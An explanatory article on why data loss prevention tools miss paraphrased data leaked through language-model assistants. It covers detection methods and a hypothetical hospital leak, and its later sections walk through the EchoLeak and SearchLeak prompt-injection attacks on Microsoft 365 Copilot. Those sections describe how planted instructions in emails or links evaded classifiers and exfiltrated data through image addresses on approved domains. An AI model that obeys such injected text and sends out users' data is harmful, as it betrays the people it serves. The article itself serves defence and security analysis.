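# Why conventional data loss prevention misses data leaked through language models

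## What do data loss prevention tools do, and how can a language model leak data?

Data loss prevention (DLP) refers to tools and rules that detect or block sensitive data moving to a person or place not entitled to it. Organisations such as hospitals and banks use it to keep health records, card numbers and unpublished accounts from getting out, whether through theft or by mistake. Language models make this harder because a model that can search an organisation's files and write email can pass on what a document means without copying a sentence of it. It can do this through an approved service, using permissions that someone deliberately granted.

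Leaks by people with legitimate access to data predate language models. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) defines data leakage as an unauthorised transfer of sensitive data from inside an organisation to an outside recipient. It identifies deliberate leaks by insiders as the hardest to catch, because an insider may be authorised to open the data. Its examples are an employee who emails a friend about a new project and an accountant who sends unreleased revenue figures over a messaging app. An AI assistant with access to staff mail is in much the same position as that accountant, because it has legitimate access to the data but could send it to someone who should not receive it.

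### Where DLP inspects data, and how it decides

Security staff sort data into three states. Data at rest sits in storage, for example on a file server. Data in motion is crossing a network, for example in an email. Data in use is open in a program, where somebody can copy, print or edit it. The distinction matters in practice because a tool can inspect data only where an administrator has installed or enabled it.

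Data loss prevention tools usually check data at four points: on endpoints, which are laptops and desktop computers; at the mail gateway, the server through which an organisation's mail passes; at the web proxy, which does the same for web traffic; and inside the cloud service that holds the documents or chat messages. The table below draws on Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, the manual for the rules in its Purview product, and adds the web route.

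| Place | State of the data | What the tool can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | In use, in motion | Copying to a USB drive or the clipboard, printing, uploading |
| Mail gateway | In motion | New messages and their attachments |
| Web proxy or managed browser | In motion | Text and files on their way to websites, public chatbots included |
| Cloud service | At rest, in use; chat also in motion | Documents in storage, the sharing of them, chat messages |

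The web route matters most for chatbots. Microsoft says its rules can inspect the traffic of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and other services, either in Microsoft's own browser or on the network. The network option covers more than 34,000 cloud applications. As of May 2026, Microsoft still labelled this web inspection a preview.

Microsoft's tool scans both existing and new files in the company's document stores. In the company's mail service, it scans only new messages, not those already in a mailbox or archive. An assistant that searches years of old mail may therefore draw on text that has never been checked against a DLP rule.

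Shapira and colleagues describe three ways a data loss prevention tool can decide whether to allow a transfer. Context-based detection uses the circumstances of the transfer, which are its source, destination, file type and time. For example, a rule might stop source code from leaving the organisation, whatever the code does. "Context" here is unrelated to a language model's context, which is the text the model works from. The second method uses tags. A person or a program attaches a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a file, and the policy acts on the label, which stays on the file even after another application has compressed it. The third method examines content, comparing the text with keywords, number patterns or document fingerprints, which are sets of hashes of short word sequences from known documents.

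Commercial rules combine these bases. In one of Microsoft's examples, a message contains 95 US social security numbers and is addressed to someone outside the organisation, so the rule tests both content and destination. Another example is a policy for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that finds externally shared documents containing protected health information, blocks access to them and sends a notification. According to the policy reference, rules can use sensitivity labels in mail and document stores but not in chat messages, and a single policy that covers both document stores and chat cannot use them in either.

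A match does not always stop the transfer. The tool may warn the user, block the action but let the user override the block and give a reason, block it outright, or quarantine a stored file. Microsoft advises administrators to run new policies in simulation mode first, because a rule that is too broad interrupts legitimate work. This approach assumes that a leak involves a recognisable item reaching a checkpoint on its way to a recipient whom a rule can classify.

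Most large organisations use two other kinds of monitoring alongside DLP. One is security information and event management (SIEM), which collects logs from many sources and raises alerts by rule. A well-configured SIEM correlates those logs and compares them with a predefined baseline of normal business activity, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) that also covers software for automated response (SOAR).

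Behavioural analytics starts from a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what a user or agent normally does. IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* explains that each new action gets a risk score based on how far it departs from that baseline. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, from ASD's ACSC, lists departures such as a login at an unusual hour, an account using services it does not normally use, and a large data download.

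### What a language model works from, and what an agent can do

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its training and on its context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces an output. That text includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier messages in the conversation and any documents that the application has added. Even when the user asks one short question, the context can include many pages that the user never sees.

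Those added documents often come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store and places the passages it finds in the model's context before the model answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates this with a financial assistant. When a user asks about a company's operating cash flow, the application searches its store and adds the company's quarterly results to the context alongside the question. RAG lets an organisation change what information its assistant can use without retraining the model. Because the retrieved passages are in the context, the assistant's output may disclose any of them, including passages that the user did not ask for and would not have thought to open.

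An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, mail or code execution, to carry out a task. The assistants discussed here are agents that work on behalf of a user. NIST describes the mechanism as a loop. Software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model's output selects a function and supplies the inputs. This structured request for another program to act or return data is a tool call. The software runs the function and adds the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. To answer a message, an agent might search a mailbox with one call, open a file with a second and send a reply with a third. Each call is an ordinary operation for the program that carries it out, but the model's output determined which call to make and with what inputs.

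This loop can let outsiders give the model instructions, because a tool's results go into the same context as the user's instructions. Indirect prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model follows as an instruction although it came in as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model may follow it. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the system will process the CV anyway.

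David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection to explain why it is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data such as a name. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because instructions and data are both just tokens from which it predicts the next one. David C accepts that developers can lower the risk by training a model to prioritise its instructions or by marking some passages as data, but he thinks they may never remove it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged party can induce to act for that party. NIST also finds that current mitigations do not protect against every technique, and advises that designers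 may need to assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input.

### Three kinds of leak

The simplest kind of leak happens when a person pastes data into a model. For example, a clerk who wants a tidier letter might copy a patient's notes into a public chatbot, which puts the notes on another company's servers. This needs no attacker and usually involves no ill will. Conventional DLP is most likely to catch this kind of leak, because the text often leaves in its original wording through a browser or clipboard that the tool can watch. Microsoft's web rules exist largely to catch such leaks, but they do not cover a clerk who retypes the notes on a personal phone.

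In the next kind of leak, an assistant discloses more than its task needs. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, imagine an assistant drafting an email to a man's current manager and mentioning that he is talking to other companies about a new job. Nobody asked for that detail or planted an instruction to include it, so again there is no attacker. Du and colleagues attribute such disclosures to the models' weak grasp of which information is appropriate for which recipient. They see more risk in tasks that combine several sources of personal data, such as a recommendation based on someone's finances, location and preferences.

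The manager in that example works for the same organisation as the job-seeker. Shapira and colleagues use a definition that requires an outside recipient, so the message would not count as a leak. It would count under the broader definition of DLP, which depends on whether the recipient was entitled to the information. The choice of definition affects detection, because a rule that applies only to external mail would not examine the message.

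The remaining kind does need an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, text from an outside source steers an assistant into sending data out. The attacker only needs to be able to alter something the model will read, which NIST calls resource control. Having an address to send an email to may be enough. The attacker does not have to steal a password or install malicious software, and the person harmed is often the assistant's own user. NIST cites research in which a model built into an email program could be made to forward messages to an attacker's inbox. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers disclosed in 2025, showed that a commercial product could be open to this kind of attack.

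Real incidents may not fit just one of these categories. NIST also describes a demonstration in which injected text led a model to persuade a user to reveal a name, which the model then passed to the attacker. The user typed the data in, as in the pasting case, but an outsider had arranged it. It is still worth establishing early whether an attacker was involved, because that determines whether there is any planted text to look for.

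People also use "leak" for two things outside these three kinds. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and an eavesdropper can sometimes infer parts of a chatbot conversation from the timing and size of encrypted network packets. Du and colleagues survey both. Neither involves an assistant sending out a document it has just retrieved, and the defences against them are largely different.

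### The hospital case

In an invented example, a hospital gives its staff an assistant that can search mail and files and send mail. A message from one of the hospital's suppliers contains text that the assistant treats as an instruction. The assistant searches the hospital's files, retrieves one about a patient's complaint and mails the supplier a summary. The summary does not include the patient's name or a record number. The assistant has permission for every step, but the supplier receives information it was not entitled to have.

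The forwarded message in NIST's example keeps its original wording, so a DLP tool with a record of the document has something to compare it with. The hospital's assistant instead wrote a new text. Security staff call this a semantic leak, the disclosure of protected information by its meaning, without the original wording or format.

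## Why do content rules miss data that a model has reworded?

Most content detectors compare an outgoing message with something the organisation already holds, such as a known document. Rewording removes whatever the detector compares, though some detectors tolerate more of it than others. One sentence from the hospital case is enough to show the differences. Suppose the complaint file contains this sentence:

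> The patient waited six hours before a doctor examined her.

The assistant's summary for the supplier puts it differently:

> A woman complained that nobody saw her until late evening.

### Keywords, patterns and exact copies

A keyword filter searches for listed words or phrases, such as the name of a secret project, so it misses text that uses synonyms instead. If the hospital had listed "patient" and "doctor", the filter would find neither word in the summary. The hospital could hardly block those words anyway, because so much of its ordinary mail contains them. Shapira and colleagues think choosing keywords accurately enough is unrealistic in most cases.

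A regular expression describes a format instead of a word. For a US social security number, the format is three digits, two digits and four digits, often with hyphens between them. Some rules add an arithmetic check. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a rule can discard most random strings of the right length. A rule finds no match if a model spells the number out in words or, like the hospital's assistant, leaves it out. Gupta and Singh (2022), in *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments*, also fault regular expressions for frequent false alarms.

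Exact data matching checks outgoing messages for values from the organisation's real records, rather than for a general format. An administrator supplies a table of values, such as patients' names and record numbers, and the tool raises an alert when a message contains them. The study site A Guide to Cloud compares this to a guard who checks each passport against a watchlist, whereas a pattern rule only checks that the object is a passport. Exact matching should produce fewer false alarms, but it detects only the values in the table. It can therefore miss a description such as "the woman with the broken hip in the end bed", which may identify a patient to everyone on the ward.

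A whole-file hash is a short value computed from an entire file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one character produces a different hash. Shapira and colleagues describe a variant that hashes only the text, so it still matches when a plain text file is saved as a Word document, but not when a letter is changed. The hospital's assistant wrote a new message, so the message's hash is unrelated to the complaint file's hash.

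### Document fingerprints, worked in numbers

Document fingerprints tolerate some editing because the program hashes short, overlapping word sequences separately and counts how many hashes an outgoing message shares with a protected document. With an index, the lookup time depends on the length of the message, not on the number of protected documents.

A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 overlapping sequences of *n* words. The sentence in the complaint file has ten words, which gives 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 three-word sequences:

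1. the patient waited
2. patient waited six
3. waited six hours
4. six hours before
5. hours before a
6. before a doctor
7. a doctor examined
8. doctor examined her

If someone changes "six" to "several", sequences 2, 3 and 4 no longer match, but the other five (62.5%) still do. Each word from the third to the eighth belongs to three sequences, so changing one of these words stops three sequences from matching. Words nearer the ends belong to only one or two.

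Changing three words gives "The patient sat six hours until a doctor saw her." Seven of the ten words are still in place and the meaning is intact, but none of the eight sequences remains. Three changes are the minimum, since changing one word breaks at most three sequences. The assistant's summary, a full paraphrase, also scores zero out of eight.

Adjusting the match threshold helps only with light edits. Microsoft gives an example in which a 50% match counts as low confidence, 70% as medium and 90% as high. If a tool applied those thresholds to the count above, the change from "six" to "several" would produce a low-confidence match. The version with three changed words would produce no match, and neither would the summary, however low an administrator set the threshold. Longer texts are easier to detect, because if a model rewrites half the sentences in a report, the tool can still match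 the other half.

Microsoft built its own feature for a narrower job. According to Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, an administrator uploads a blank standard form, such as a patent template, and the tool recognises completed copies. The tool misses any document that lacks some of the form's original text, and in exact mode even a small deviation prevents a match. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* sets a minimum template length of 256 characters, because a shorter template has too few word patterns for reliable matching. The hospital could use this feature to stop someone emailing the complaint form, but it would not detect a summary of what a patient wrote on the form.

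In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) used three language models to paraphrase paragraphs from scientific articles and inserted the results into other articles. A 2012 detector that matches word sequences found 8% of the reused text, compared with 35% on an older test set from its own period. Most of the paraphrasing prompts asked for a version for a professional audience and did not tell the model to avoid the original wording. An assistant trying only to write a readable summary could therefore evade this kind of matching unintentionally.

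### Sorted skip-grams, an early attempt to survive rephrasing

Shapira and colleagues tried to make fingerprints more robust in 2013. Their method also uses short word sequences, but it allows gaps. A "1-skip-3-gram" is three words in order, with at most one word left out between them. The program sorts the three words alphabetically, so changing their order makes no difference. It also discards any sequence that appears in a non-confidential document, which keeps standard disclaimers and common phrases from causing alarms.

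With one skip allowed, the ten-word sentence has 22 sequences: the original eight, plus 14 with a gap. Changing three words breaks all eight ordinary sequences but leaves five of the 14 with a gap intact. One of them is "patient six hours", which skips the replacement for "waited". In the paper's example, the confidential text is a headline about Barack Obama inviting Benjamin Netanyahu to the White House, and the outgoing text is a longer sentence with the same news. The two texts have no ordinary three-word fingerprints in common, but they share three sorted skip-grams.

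The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen confidential text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On passages that paid workers had rephrased by hand, the best ordinary fingerprint scored 0.923 and the new method 0.986. In another test, on news articles, the researchers used Microsoft Word to replace every third word with a synonym, and both methods scored above 0.98. That test was probably too easy, because Word must have left many of those words unchanged. If it had replaced every third word, no three-word sequence would have remained intact.

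The better results required a larger database and more checking time, because with six skips allowed, each word starts about 28 sequences instead of one. For the same amount of text, the database held about 46 times as many records as that of the ordinary fingerprint that did best on hand-rephrased passages, and checking ran at about an eighth of the speed. Shapira and colleagues warn that synchronising such a database with every employee's laptop may be impractical. They also concede that a determined attacker could evade the method, for example by encoding the words.

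A language model can evade skip-gram matching without encoding anything. The method still depends on the original words, and the hospital's summary shares only two with the complaint, "a" and "her". A three-word sequence cannot match on two words, however many skips the program allows. The paid workers evidently kept enough of the original wording for the method to work, but a model need not keep that much.

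### Named entities and trained classifiers

Named-entity recognition can find names without a copy of the document or a list of names. A trained program labels words as people, organisations or places by using the words around them. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines this with regular expressions. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) notes that such tools use more processor time than patterns alone. Entity recognition misses people who are described instead of named, such as "a woman" in the hospital's summary.

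Less drastic changes can also hide data from a detector. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. Presidio, one of the detectors, found 23% of details that appeared in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as a first initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number. It found 7% of the most sensitive group of details, which includes health information. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, found 84% of partial details and 77% of the most sensitive group.

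Part of that gap comes from coverage. *CAPID* (2026) notes of its own tests that Presidio handles fewer categories of personal data than researchers often include, and that it cannot find a category it has no rule or label for. The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of rewording alone, but it still gives a hospital reason to doubt that a general-purpose tool will find diagnoses.

Developers train a classifier on confidential and ordinary documents, and it scores each new text as a whole by which group it resembles. Of the conventional methods, this one should have the best chance against a language model, and Gupta and Singh credit statistical analysis with identifying sensitive documents even after extreme modification. But Shapira and colleagues explain that a classifier relies on the statistics of the whole text, so it cannot find a confidential passage in a longer, mostly harmless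 document. An email with one sentence about a complaint among three paragraphs on delivery dates would look like supplier mail. Shapira and colleagues add that classifiers need many training documents and raise many false alarms.

Commercial products usually combine several of these methods. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes the main products as combinations of patterns, trained classifiers and cloud-based analysis. A combination catches whatever any of its parts catches, which helps with mixed material such as a file that contains both names and card numbers. It adds little when a short paraphrase contains nothing that any of the parts can match.

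### How much gets past patterns and entity recognition

In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) measured how much sensitive text two kinds of filter let through. Each filter sat between a user and a cloud-hosted model and replaced whatever it detected with a placeholder. One used only regular expressions, while the other added Presidio's entity recognition. The researchers generated 1,300 synthetic prompts from templates and marked the sensitive passages with 4,014 annotations.

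| Type of prompt | Prompts | Annotations | Leak rate, regular expressions | Leak rate, with entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with personal data | 500 | 1,946 | 81.2% | 15.3% |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 300 | 730 | 52.1% | 31.8% |
| Prose that identifies someone by description | 200 | 220 | 100% | 95.0% |
| Proprietary code | 300 | 1,118 | 90.5% | 58.5% |

In these combined leak rates, an annotation counts as leaked if its text appears verbatim in the outgoing prompt, either in full or as a fragment of at least four characters. This standard is strict, since a common word can count as a leak. The strictness matters most for prompts that identify someone by description, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. With entity recognition, only 11.4% of those annotations got through verbatim in full, and fragments account for the rest of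 the 95.0% combined rate.

Agyemang and colleagues accept that character matching is a noisy measure for such prompts, so they also checked meaning. They used a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to assess whether 20 of the filtered prompts still identified the same person or organisation. It classified 19 as identifying after either filter, and all 20 when another local model had also rephrased the prompts to remove identifying details.

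The judge had also answered yes for 19 of the 20 prompts before any filtering, so the filters made no measurable difference. Twenty prompts and a small judge cannot establish a precise rate, but Agyemang and colleagues' explanation is convincing. A question about an executive whose spouse works for a competitor is about that relationship and would be useless without it, so the rephrasing model kept it.

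The figures are for text that people send to a chatbot, before any model has reworded the sensitive data in it. Such data is easier to detect than data a model has reworded. The hospital's summary is most like the prompts that identify someone by description, and both filters did worst on those.

### Where patterns still work

Pattern matching works well on data whose exact characters matter. In the *LLM-Redactor* tests, regular expressions alone let through no complete email addresses, Amazon access keys or bearer tokens (strings that give a program access to a service). Access keys and card numbers are useless to a thief unless the characters are exact, so an agent that leaks one will usually have copied it verbatim. A thief could have a model encode the characters first, but accidental leaks and many deliberate ones will not involve encoding.

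Someone still has to write a rule for each format. The same filter missed every social security number, although these have a fixed format, which suggests that it had no rule for them. Even with entity recognition, 79.8% of employee numbers leaked until the researchers added a single rule for their format, after which none did.

Detection rates also vary between products designed to find the same data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with social security numbers, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The paper also cites work in which language models were worse than a pattern-based method at detecting social security numbers. An organisation that replaced its pattern rules with a language model could therefore lose some protection.

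### Can a detector read for meaning?

Detectors that take account of meaning do not always perform better than those that only compare words. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one for prompts that employees send to chatbots. It combines patterns, entity recognition and a comparison with a knowledge graph, which is a map of the organisation's projects, terms and how they relate. On a set of business scenarios, it caught 68.2% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 78.6% of the safe ones. Regular expressions alone also caught 68.2% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged only 50% of the safe ones. Plain keyword blocking caught every unsafe prompt and also wrongly flagged 50% of the safe ones.

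Desai and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the knowledge graph, which flagged company terms in harmless contexts. Their figures imply that this test had 22 unsafe prompts and 28 safe ones, so each unsafe prompt changes recall by more than four percentage points. The paper's introduction reports a false positive rate below 12%, but its results on business scenarios do not support that figure. In a test on personal data, removing the pattern rules cut recall from 70% to 15%, while removing the entity recognition or the knowledge graph changed nothing. *SafeGPT* is weak evidence that reading for meaning works, but the study is also too small and the system too poorly calibrated to show that this approach cannot work.

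In a better test, Park, Kim and Shim (2026, *PolicyGuard*) gave a language model a 106-line policy in plain English, with definitions and examples of sensitive content, and had it decide whether to allow each prompt to a coding assistant. They fixed the policy before the final test, on 927 prompts. The model blocked or referred for review 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. With only a one-line instruction to classify prompts, the same model stopped 60.1%.

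Results also depended on the model. With the same policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4% of the prompts with a false positive rate of 1.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1% with a false positive rate of 14.7%.

That is a strong result for what the test contained, but few of the test prompts resemble the hospital's leak. The prompts the classifier had to block included passwords, personal data and attempts to manipulate the classifier itself. Confidential business information made up less than a third of the labels in the full data set, and some of it carried a marker such as "internal only". The hospital's summary has no marker, so a model would have to infer from ordinary English that the sentence concerns a real patient and that the supplier should not have it.

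If the hospital sends 10,000 legitimate messages a day, a false positive rate of 3.0% also means that about 300 of them are wrongly stopped. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag too much ordinary traffic. It therefore sets thresholds using 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that each detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of them. At that rate, the hospital would have about ten false alarms a day, which a small team could review. *PolicyGuard* does not show how much its model would catch at a false positive rate that low.

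*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that checks prompts with both pattern rules and a purpose-trained model. The model also uses the surrounding text, because the same date can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in the next. The paper presents these checks as a way to reduce exposure and does not claim that they catch every sensitive value.

### Comparing a message with a known source

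A detector may do better if it can compare the message with the document behind it, for example by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In the 2025 plagiarism test, word-sequence matching found 8% of the reused text, and the best embedding method found 82%. About two-fifths of what that embedding method flagged was wrong (58% precision). Two other embedding methods flagged a larger share of genuine but edited paragraphs than of plagiarised ones, probably because the paired articles covered similar subjects. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) adds that the 2025 paraphrases were relatively easy to detect with embeddings.

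The next round of the same contest was more realistic, and it showed that word matching can still trace some reworded text to its sources. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had models combine two to four scientific papers into a new one and asked contestants to find the sources among 100,000 articles. A simple ranking by shared words, with rare words counting for more, placed 58% of the sources in its top ten. The best team combined word matching with embeddings and reached 85%. The organisers explain that technical terms often survive heavy paraphrasing and that a long paper contains many of them. They had also expected models to leave numbers unchanged, but matching on numbers alone found only 17%.

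A leaked report on a new drug may therefore keep enough unusual words to identify it, but the hospital's one-sentence summary has none. The contest's organisers had also selected generated papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, so the results somewhat overstate how well every method works.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, use a language model's predictions instead of a similarity score. The model calculates the probability of the suspicious text *P* on its own, and again with a possible source *S* in its context. The score is the difference between the logarithms:

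log *p*(*P* | *S*) − log *p*(*P*)

A text that draws on a source should be easier to predict given that source, even where the wording differs. On article pairs from the 2025 contest, the method detected about 97% of cases of reuse, with a false positive rate of about 20%. Overlap of short character sequences detected 96%, but with a false positive rate of 39%. Overlap does much better here than in the original contest because the task is only to decide whether one article reuses anything from another, not to identify which passages it took.

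Two texts about the same event can also make each other easier to predict, even when neither draws on the other. Guo and colleagues tested this with news articles. A version of their method that used the average score flagged 63% of same-topic pairs as reuse, while a version trained on the pattern of scores across the text flagged 0.125%. For the hospital, such a method could in principle connect the summary to the complaint. But the model must process the message again for each candidate document, so somebody has to narrow the candidates first. The researchers also tested mainly long scientific articles. *SemTrace* (2026) instead describes planting marks in documents beforehand, and reports that the marks were partly detectable after paraphrase.

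### When the leak is a single word

Better content analysis does not help when the message has almost no content. Suppose the supplier gets the assistant to answer whether any patient has complained about the supplier's infusion pump. The assistant replies "Yes." The reply contains no name, number or phrase from the complaint file, and it is identical to thousands of harmless replies. The supplier still learns the protected fact, because the question contained all the detail.

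Questions of this kind can also reveal whether a particular document exists. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes natural-looking questions that an assistant can answer accurately only if its private store contains a certain document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes how to infer the same thing from ordinary, informative answers. Revealing that a psychiatric clinic holds a record on a named person discloses private information, whatever the record contains.

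A detector that examines the question along with the answer has a better chance of catching the leak, but it cannot block only the answers that disclose something. If it blocked "Yes" and allowed "No", the supplier could infer "Yes" from the missing reply. The hospital would have to refuse the question whichever answer was true, so it would need to decide, before the assistant searches for anything, that the supplier may not ask it.

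## Which parts of the leak happen where security tools cannot look?

A detector that recognised every paraphrase would still miss leaked data that never passed through it. Conventional tools inspect data at a few fixed points, but an assistant moves data through several others between the file and the outside recipient. Some of those other points are inside the AI provider's systems, where a customer cannot install anything.

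### The path from file to recipient

A leak through an assistant can involve six stages. The table shows which conventional tools the hospital might have at each.

| Stage | Conventional tool | What the tool can read |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | DLP scan, access log | The file, its label and the account that opened it |
| Model's context | Usually none | Nothing |
| Model's output | Usually none | Nothing, until the output reaches a screen or another program |
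| Tool call | Log of the program called | The action, the account and the time |
| Rendered page | Browser content policy, endpoint DLP | The domains from which the page loads images; copying and printing |
| Outside recipient | Mail gateway, web proxy | The message or web request, if it takes that route and the tool can decrypt it |

A DLP tool may already have scanned and labelled the complaint in the document store. The assistant uses a staff member's permissions, so the access log records that this person's account opened the file. The supplier's message is in a mailbox with a separate log, and neither log links the message to the opening of the file.

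Software then copies both texts into the model's context, often on servers that the AI provider runs. Nobody emails, uploads or prints anything at this stage, so rules for those actions do not apply. But the outsider's text and the confidential file first come together in the context, and a person who could read it would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

The model's output is new text. If that text is a tool call to send mail, the mail program receives a valid request from an authorised account and logs the sender, recipient and time. An ordinary mail log does not record the text that led the model to make the request.

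If the output is an answer on a screen, the browser may fetch images from other servers to display it. The web address of each request can contain data, which the server's owner can read in the server's log. A website can give the browser a content policy, which lists the domains from which its pages may load material. The policy restricts where requests go but does not check them for confidential data.

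The hospital's assistant sends its summary by email, so the mail gateway has one chance to block it, but recognising a paraphrase is difficult. An image request never passes through the mail gateway. A web proxy could read it, but only by decrypting it, because browsers encrypt almost all web traffic.

To keep connections fast, Microsoft advises customers not to decrypt Microsoft 365 traffic on their networks, including with DLP systems, proxies and secure web gateways. It also advises them to bypass inspection devices and avoid duplicating controls that Microsoft 365 already has. A hospital that follows this advice keeps whatever DLP runs inside Microsoft's service, but its own network equipment can record little more than where each connection went, when, and how much data it carried.

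### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract an organisation's data by sending one email. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything, so researchers call it a zero-click attack. The fullest account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), comes from Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, and explains how each safeguard failed.

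The attack began when an employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The researchers had written a long email with sections on many common staff topics, so that a question on any of them could bring it up. The model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the data out in its request for the image.

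Copilot could not send email by itself (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the attack needed the image to get data out. Five controls between the attacker's email and the attacker's server might have stopped the attack.

| Control | What it could inspect | Why the event passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | An incoming email containing only text | The email had no malicious attachment or other usual sign of an attack |
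| Injection classifier | The email's text, before it reached the model | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient and did not mention an AI |
| Link redaction | Copilot's answer, before the user could click on anything | The filter removed external links in their usual format but missed an alternative format |
| Browser content policy | The domain of the image request | The request went to a Microsoft Teams address on the approved list |
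| Network monitoring | An encrypted connection from the browser to Microsoft | The destination was a service that staff use all day |

The Teams address belonged to a service that fetches web content on a user's behalf. It received the browser's request and made a second request to the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address. Because a Microsoft server made this second request, the content policy had no effect on it, and the hospital's network would probably have carried no connection to the attacker.

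The first and last rows of the table are inferences. Reddy and Gujral assume that an ordinary mail filter would deliver a text-only email, and neither they nor Ravia examined a customer's network logs. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack. They expect that monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses would have failed and that a stricter content policy would have worked, but they tested neither.

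Of the three middle controls, the classifier checked the attacker's email, the link filter checked an answer that contained the stolen data, and the content policy checked the destination of the request. None of them took into account that outside text had determined what the model did with the organisation's internal data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the clearest warning sign in the attack. A control that looked for it would need information about where each passage in the context came from, which a mail filter or a browser does not have.

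The user had little chance of noticing the leak. Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, but the email contained an instruction not to cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and nobody has reported criminals using the flaw. This is somewhat less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because customers' own tools would have recorded very little and the assurance rests mainly on Microsoft's records.

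Ravia believes no administrator setting could have prevented the attack at the time. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft has since added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts, though this means Copilot ignores some relevant mail.

EchoLeak was less novel than its publicity suggested. Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, read text from an attacker and had some way to send data out.

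### SearchLeak and the timing of a check

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis used a similar route to get data out of Copilot's enterprise search with one click from the victim (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, with the attacker's instructions in the part of the link that normally holds a search term. Copilot followed them as if the victim had typed them. The link gave a tool that checks for dangerous domains no grounds for blocking it, because the domain was Microsoft's own.

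Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the subject line of an email. A subject line can be enough to do harm, since some services put security codes there. Microsoft had a safeguard that converted any HTML in the answer to plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so it had already requested the image by then.

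The content policy failed much as it had with EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, which has a feature that fetches an image from any address it receives, so Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server. Varonis recommends that organisations review every approved domain for similar features, and that developers clean up an answer before the browser displays any of it. It also suggests looking for Copilot search links with unusually long encoded search terms, which is one sign of the attack that a customer could find.

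Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its report on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, and Varonis called it critical. A security team that deals with flaws in order of score could reasonably have given this one low priority, although it exposed whatever the victim could search.

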